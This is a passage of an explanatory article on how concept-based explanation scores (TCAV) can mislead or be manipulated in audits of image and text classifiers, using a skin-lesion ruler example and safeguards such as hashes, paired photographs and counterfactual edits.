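| 0% | 25.9 | 62 | 94 | 61 | 98 |

(The accuracies for the balanced version actually give a gap of 4.0, by the calculation that reproduces the other four figures.)

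The scores show which way the training data leaned but not how much the imbalance mattered. When the share of men among the doctors fell from 100% to 75%, the accuracy gap shrank by four fifths, but the difference between the "man" and "woman" scores for doctors fell only from 46 to 39. All four scores for the balanced version are above 80, so any one of them would look like strong evidence of bias on its own.

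Even the version trained only on female nurses had a score of 98 for "man" in the nurse class, so the scores didn't show which occupation the model associated with men. The set-up is also in doubt. Tong and Kagal report using pictures of the opposite gender as non-concept examples. Swapping the two sets reverses the CAV, so the scores for "man" and "woman" should add up to roughly 100, but they add up to between 149 and 174.

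Tong and Kagal also found that most of the people in their concept pictures were white, so their gender vectors partly measured race. In a second experiment, this raised the scores for volleyball players but not for basketball players. They hadn't intended this, but someone could skew the pictures on purpose to get a particular score.

Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Procedural Fairness*, applied TCAV to a classifier that flags toxic comments. They built each concept from 100 adjectives inserted into the sentence "They are ...". Very negative adjectives scored 0.87 for the label "toxicity" and 0.92 for "insult", while neutral and positive ones scored 0 for every label. When the sentence named an identity group instead of "they", the classifier became sensitive to neutral words for some labels, and in some cases to positive ones. The classifier's developers had already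 adjusted it to reduce bias in its results, so the usual fairness measures could have missed this sensitivity.

The CAV in this study is the average activation of 50 concept sentences, with no non-concept examples. This gives an attacker one fewer input to manipulate, but it also changes the neutral score. A set of random tweets with no common theme scored 0 instead of 0.5, so an auditor can't read these scores in the usual way. Auditors can check text more easily than images, since they can read the list of adjectives but can't see a slight change to a picture's pixels.

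### When one party gains from the result

Unlike these researchers, a company whose product is under review has a stake in the findings. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that such a company may not need an attack. Several explanations can fit the same model, and there is no ground truth for choosing between them, so the company can pick one that nobody can contest.

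A company using TCAV could try 12 layers, three ways of fitting the CAV and three sets of non-concept examples, which would give it 108 correctly calculated scores to choose from. If each score had an independent 5% chance of suiting the company by luck, the chance of finding at least one suitable score would be 99.6%. The real chance is lower because scores from neighbouring layers tend to be similar, but a single reported score is still weak evidence unless the auditor fixed these choices in advance.

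Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, measured how far a dishonest company could mislead with another kind of explanation, a simple model that imitates a complicated one. Using tables of personal data, they looked for simple models that were at most half as unfair as the models they were meant to explain. A simple model's fidelity is the share of cases in which it agrees with the complicated one. With logistic regression as the simple model, fidelity stayed above 92% for income data, 96% for bank marketing, 81% for criminal reoffending and 90% for credit card default.

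An explanation can have high fidelity to a model and still give a false picture of it. Suppose a model approves 50% of men and 30% of women, and the two groups are equally large. An explanation that approves another 10% of the women halves the gap, yet disagrees with the model on only 5% of applicants.

The misleading explanations that Aïvodji and colleagues designed for one group of people also had similar fidelity for people outside that group and for other models, so an auditor can't rely on high fidelity to rule out fairwashing. The study didn't cover concept scores, which have no direct equivalent of fidelity. The closest is probably the accuracy of the linear classifier behind the CAV, which can also stay high when the score is false.

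### A skin-lesion classifier and its rulers

*On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers* (2020) used TCAV to test whether concepts that dermatologists use influenced a classifier. According to a survey, *eXplainable Artificial Intelligence on Medical Images* (2023), the accuracies were not high, but the scores agreed with specialists' reasoning. A company selling a skin-lesion classifier would have an incentive to submit such a result in an audit.

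Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a vendor's classifier relies on rulers, which doctors may put beside a skin lesion to record its size. If doctors do this more often when they suspect cancer, the classifier could learn to treat the ruler as a sign of cancer. The concept examples are skin photographs with rulers, the non-concept examples are skin photographs without them, and the class images show confirmed cancers. The vendor wants the ruler concept to receive a low importance score.

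The vendor may be able to get one with genuine, unedited photographs. Let $p$ be the share of large lesions among the concept examples and $q$ their share among the non-concept examples. Let $s_r$ and $s_b$ be the classifier's average sensitivities to rulers and to large lesions. If the CAV is a difference of means, and a ruler and a large lesion each shift the activations by a fixed amount, then

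$$\text{magnitude}=s_r+(p-q)\,s_b .$$

If $s_r=0.3$, $s_b=0.5$ and $p=0.4$, the score is 0.3 when both sets have the same share of large lesions, which correctly shows that the classifier relies on rulers. If the vendor instead supplies non-concept examples that all show large lesions, the score becomes $0.3-0.6\times0.5=0$. A critic can also manipulate the score against an honest vendor whose classifier ignores rulers. Using only large lesions with rulers and only small lesions without them gives a score of 0.5.

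The table shows what the auditor can conclude, depending on who supplies each input. The auditor supplies any input that the first column doesn't mention.

| Who supplies what | Manipulations still open | What a low score supports | What a high score supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor supplies the model, all the pictures and the finished score | All of them, including reporting only a convenient run | Almost nothing | Suspicion of reliance, since the vendor had every chance to hide it |
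| Vendor supplies the model, class images and non-concept examples | Selecting either set of pictures; altering class images or the model | Very little | Reliance on rulers, or on something that differs between the two example sets |
| Vendor supplies the model and class images | Selecting or altering class images; altering the model | Little, because the vendor controls every vote | Reliance on rulers, or on something that often appears with them |
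| Vendor supplies only the model | Altering the model | No consistent effect at this layer, if the model is unaltered | As above, but for a set of cancers the vendor didn't choose |
| Vendor supplies the model, and an outside group the concept examples | Altering the model; selecting or altering the ruler pictures | Little, even if the vendor is honest | Little, until the auditor repeats the test with other ruler pictures |

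TCAV needs the network's activations and gradients, so a vendor that keeps its weights secret has to run the calculation itself. The auditor then receives only the final score and can check almost nothing.

A vendor that supplies all the class images can easily manipulate the score by choosing which ones to submit. Suppose it has 1,000 photographs of cancers and calculates that 200 of them have a negative sensitivity to rulers. It can submit only those 200 and expect a sign-count score near 0. The auditor would see 200 real cancers and nothing suspicious in any single picture.

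The auditor might also use a concept detector to sort photographs by whether they contain a ruler. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth, Mächtle and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that can produce a picture the network still classifies as a stop sign, although the detector attached to the network no longer recognises an octagon. A vendor could try to hide rulers from a detector in the same way, so people should do the sorting.

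Even if the auditor supplies all the pictures, the vendor can still alter the model before handing it over. In theory, the vendor can reverse the score without changing the model's output for any real photograph, although no one has demonstrated this on a real network. The vendor could also submit a different model from the one it sells.

### High scores, low scores and who wants them

If only the vendor could have manipulated the scores, a high score for rulers deserves more trust than a low one, because no vendor would want a high score. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an honest analysis gives a high score for 80% of classifiers that rely on rulers and for 10% of those that don't. A high score is then eight times as likely if the classifier relies on rulers, and a low score is 4.5 times as likely if it doesn't (90% against 20%). The table shows what happens to these ratios if a vendor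 turns 60% of high scores into low ones, or if a critic turns 60% of low scores into high ones.

| Who interferes | High scores among classifiers that rely on rulers | High scores among those that don't | Weight of a high score as evidence of reliance | Weight of a low score as evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 80% | 10% | 8 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |
| Vendor | 32% | 4% | 8 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
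| Critic | 92% | 64% | 1.4 to 1 | 4.5 to 1 |

The vendor's interference makes a low score almost uninformative but leaves a high score as informative as before. Interference by the critic has the opposite effect. The auditor should therefore consider whether the result suits the person who could have influenced it. A vendor may sometimes want a high score, for example to show that its classifier uses a lesion's irregular border, and the auditor should then be more sceptical of a high score.

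The vendor may have less success with classifiers that rely on the concept, since the geometry of the CAV suggests that a concept is harder to hide when the network relies on it. If the vendor could hide only 40% of the justified high scores but 60% of the unjustified ones, the weight of a high score would rise to 12 to 1.

In practice, an attacker could also exaggerate a concept's importance. Slight edits were enough to make corgis seem to matter for classifying honeycombs, so a competitor who controlled a public set of ruler photographs could try to discredit a sound classifier by making it seem to rely on rulers. The vendor's best defence would be to repeat the analysis with ruler photographs from another source.

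The 8 to 1 in the example may be too high, because honest analyses can also produce scores that are too low or too high. The digit classifier that relied almost entirely on colour had a neutral score for colour, and Tong and Kagal's balanced classifier had scores above 80 for both genders.

An auditor also can't use a low score to rule out shortcuts they didn't test. For example, a classifier with a low score for rulers might still rely on surgical ink or a clinic's lighting. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added artefacts to the data and trained models to rely on them. The three types of explanation they tested, including concept-based ones, were ineffective at detecting this reliance when the user didn't know which artefact to look for, especially if it was hard to see, such as a blurred background.

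### What the safeguards block and miss

If the auditor collects the ruler photographs and keeps them secret, the vendor can't alter them or tune the model to them. The auditor can still choose photographs badly, as Tong and Kagal did with their pictures of men and women, and a model altered in a more general way could still mislead the audit. Secrecy also makes it harder for others to check the audit. One solution is to publish the photographs' hashes before the audit and the photographs afterwards.

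A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and in practice any change to the file produces a different code. Comparing hashes shows whether anyone has changed the pictures, the saved CAVs or the model's weights since the hashes were recorded. A hospital could also compare hashes to check that it is running the model the auditor examined. But the comparison can't detect changes that a supplier made to the pictures before the auditor recorded their hashes.

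Repeated draws of non-concept examples don't help if they all come from a collection that the vendor has filled with large lesions. Drawing from several independent collections is better, and so is photographing each lesion with and without a ruler. With paired photographs, both sets contain the same lesions, so $p=q$ and lesion size has no effect on the score.

Testing several layers and methods makes it harder for a vendor to report only the most convenient result, as long as the auditor chooses the layers and methods beforehand. It offers less protection against altered concept examples, which can affect every layer and every method that uses them. Agreement between methods is more convincing if each uses different examples.

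#### Checking what the CAV represents

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) showed in *Probing the Probes* that a CAV's accuracy is weak evidence that it represents its concept. Using ResNet50 and 148 concepts such as "horse", they first trained an ordinary linear classifier for each concept. They then collected pictures that it had wrongly identified as containing the concept and trained a second classifier on these mistakes. The second classifier's training set for "horse" contained no horses. These second classifiers still detected their concepts with an average accuracy of 74%, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones.

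The CAVs from the two kinds of classifier had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. The CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear together, had a similarity of 0.44. Much of an ordinary CAV for "horse" may therefore represent things that often surround horses, such as grass.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues suggest a stricter test that replaces the backgrounds of the test pictures with random ones. The ordinary classifiers' accuracy then fell from 83% to 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Training with outlines of the objects raised it only to about 60%. An auditor could test for rulers in the same way, by checking whether the CAV still detects them on paper, fabric or healthy skin.

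The test might also expose altered concept examples, because a CAV that had learned an attacker's pixel pattern would do badly on unaltered photographs of rulers. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues didn't include an attacker, though, and an attack that changed the CAV's direction only slightly could still pass the test.

In *ConceptSMILE*, Mollapour, Dehghani and colleagues (2026) black out parts of a picture, record how a concept detector's output changes, and fit a second model to these changes to show which parts of the picture the detector responds to. They tried this on 40 photographs of the retina from four collections, with lesions, blood vessels and the optic disc as concepts. The detectors were MedSAM, which outlines structures in medical images, and Qwen2.5-VL, which answers questions about pictures.

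Qwen2.5-VL's output changed more when blood vessels covered more of the relevant area, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.71 in the four collections. For MedSAM, the correlation was statistically significant in only three of 12 combinations of concept and collection.

In another test, similar to the ruler question, they added a date or a hospital logo to each picture and measured how much the new explanation overlapped with the original, from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical). With the date, the overlap for MedSAM and the optic disc was at least 0.96 in every collection. With the logo, the overlap for MedSAM and blood vessels was between 0.25 and 0.43.

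This would help an auditor decide whether a ruler detector is reliable, but it wouldn't show whether a diagnosis depends on the ruler. Mollapour and colleagues state that their results do not prove causation, and they did not test TCAV scores or deliberate attacks. Some of the published figures also need correcting, because many of the accuracies listed for Qwen2.5-VL are identical to figures in a separate table on how well the second model fits.

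Their study also had to leave out Google's Gemini because sending it so many altered pictures seemed to trigger the provider's restrictions. An auditor who plans thousands of queries should have the vendor's written agreement.

#### Changing only the ruler

The most direct check is a counterfactual edit, which doesn't require a CAV. The auditor adds or removes only the ruler and sees whether the diagnosis changes. In a text example from Nejadgholi and colleagues, a toxicity classifier gave "I saw these people." a toxicity probability of 0.01. Adding "They are terrible." raised it to 0.56, while adding "They are wonderful." left it at 0.01.

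For the skin classifier, the auditor could photograph 200 lesions with and without a ruler. The ruler might change 18 diagnoses, 15 from harmless to cancer and three the other way. A split at least this uneven would occur less than 1% of the time if the ruler had no systematic effect. If no diagnosis changes, the auditor can be 95% confident that rulers change fewer than about 1.5% of diagnoses for lesions of this kind, whereas a low TCAV score puts no upper limit on that percentage.

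This test doesn't use the concept examples, the non-concept examples or the gradient, so tampering with them doesn't affect it. A model altered to change its gradients but not its outputs on real photographs would get the same result as the original. The vendor could still cheat by submitting a different model or by training the classifier to recognise the audit's photographs, which is a reason to keep the photographs secret.

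Editing existing photographs takes less work than taking new ones but is less reliable. The network may not respond to a pasted-in ruler as it would to a real one, and blacking a ruler out leaves a dark patch that could itself affect the diagnosis. The auditor also has to suspect rulers before testing for them. TCAV can help because, once the CAVs are available, an auditor can quickly test dozens of concepts and then take new photographs only for the most worrying ones.

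### Known cases and legal duties

The evidence that someone can falsify a concept score comes from research experiments, not from documented deceptions of real audits. We can infer little from this about how often real audits are deceived, because a successful manipulation leaves an ordinary-looking score, and an auditor who never sees the original pictures has nothing to compare it with.

The European Union's AI Act may increase demand for audits, because it places special duties on high-risk AI systems. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 in areas such as recruitment and credit assessment, and to 2 August 2028 for products such as medical devices, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). A skin-lesion classifier would probably fall under the later date. If it is on the market by then, the duties will apply only if its design changes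 significantly afterwards.

The duties could also be lighter for medical products. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Omnibus* (2026) reports that the provisional agreement on the amendment included a way to limit the Act's requirements where medical device law already imposes similar ones.

Nothing suggests that the Act specifically requires concept-based explanations. The technical standards that will accompany it could set more detailed requirements, but they are late, which is one reason for the postponement according to Legal 500. It is therefore uncertain whether any standard will require concept scores, or proof that nobody has tampered with them.

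The amendment does make it easier to check concept pictures for bias. Companies that provide or use any AI system may now process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, if this is strictly necessary, according to Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Such data include ethnic origin, which an auditor would need to know to notice that most of the people in a set of concept pictures are white.
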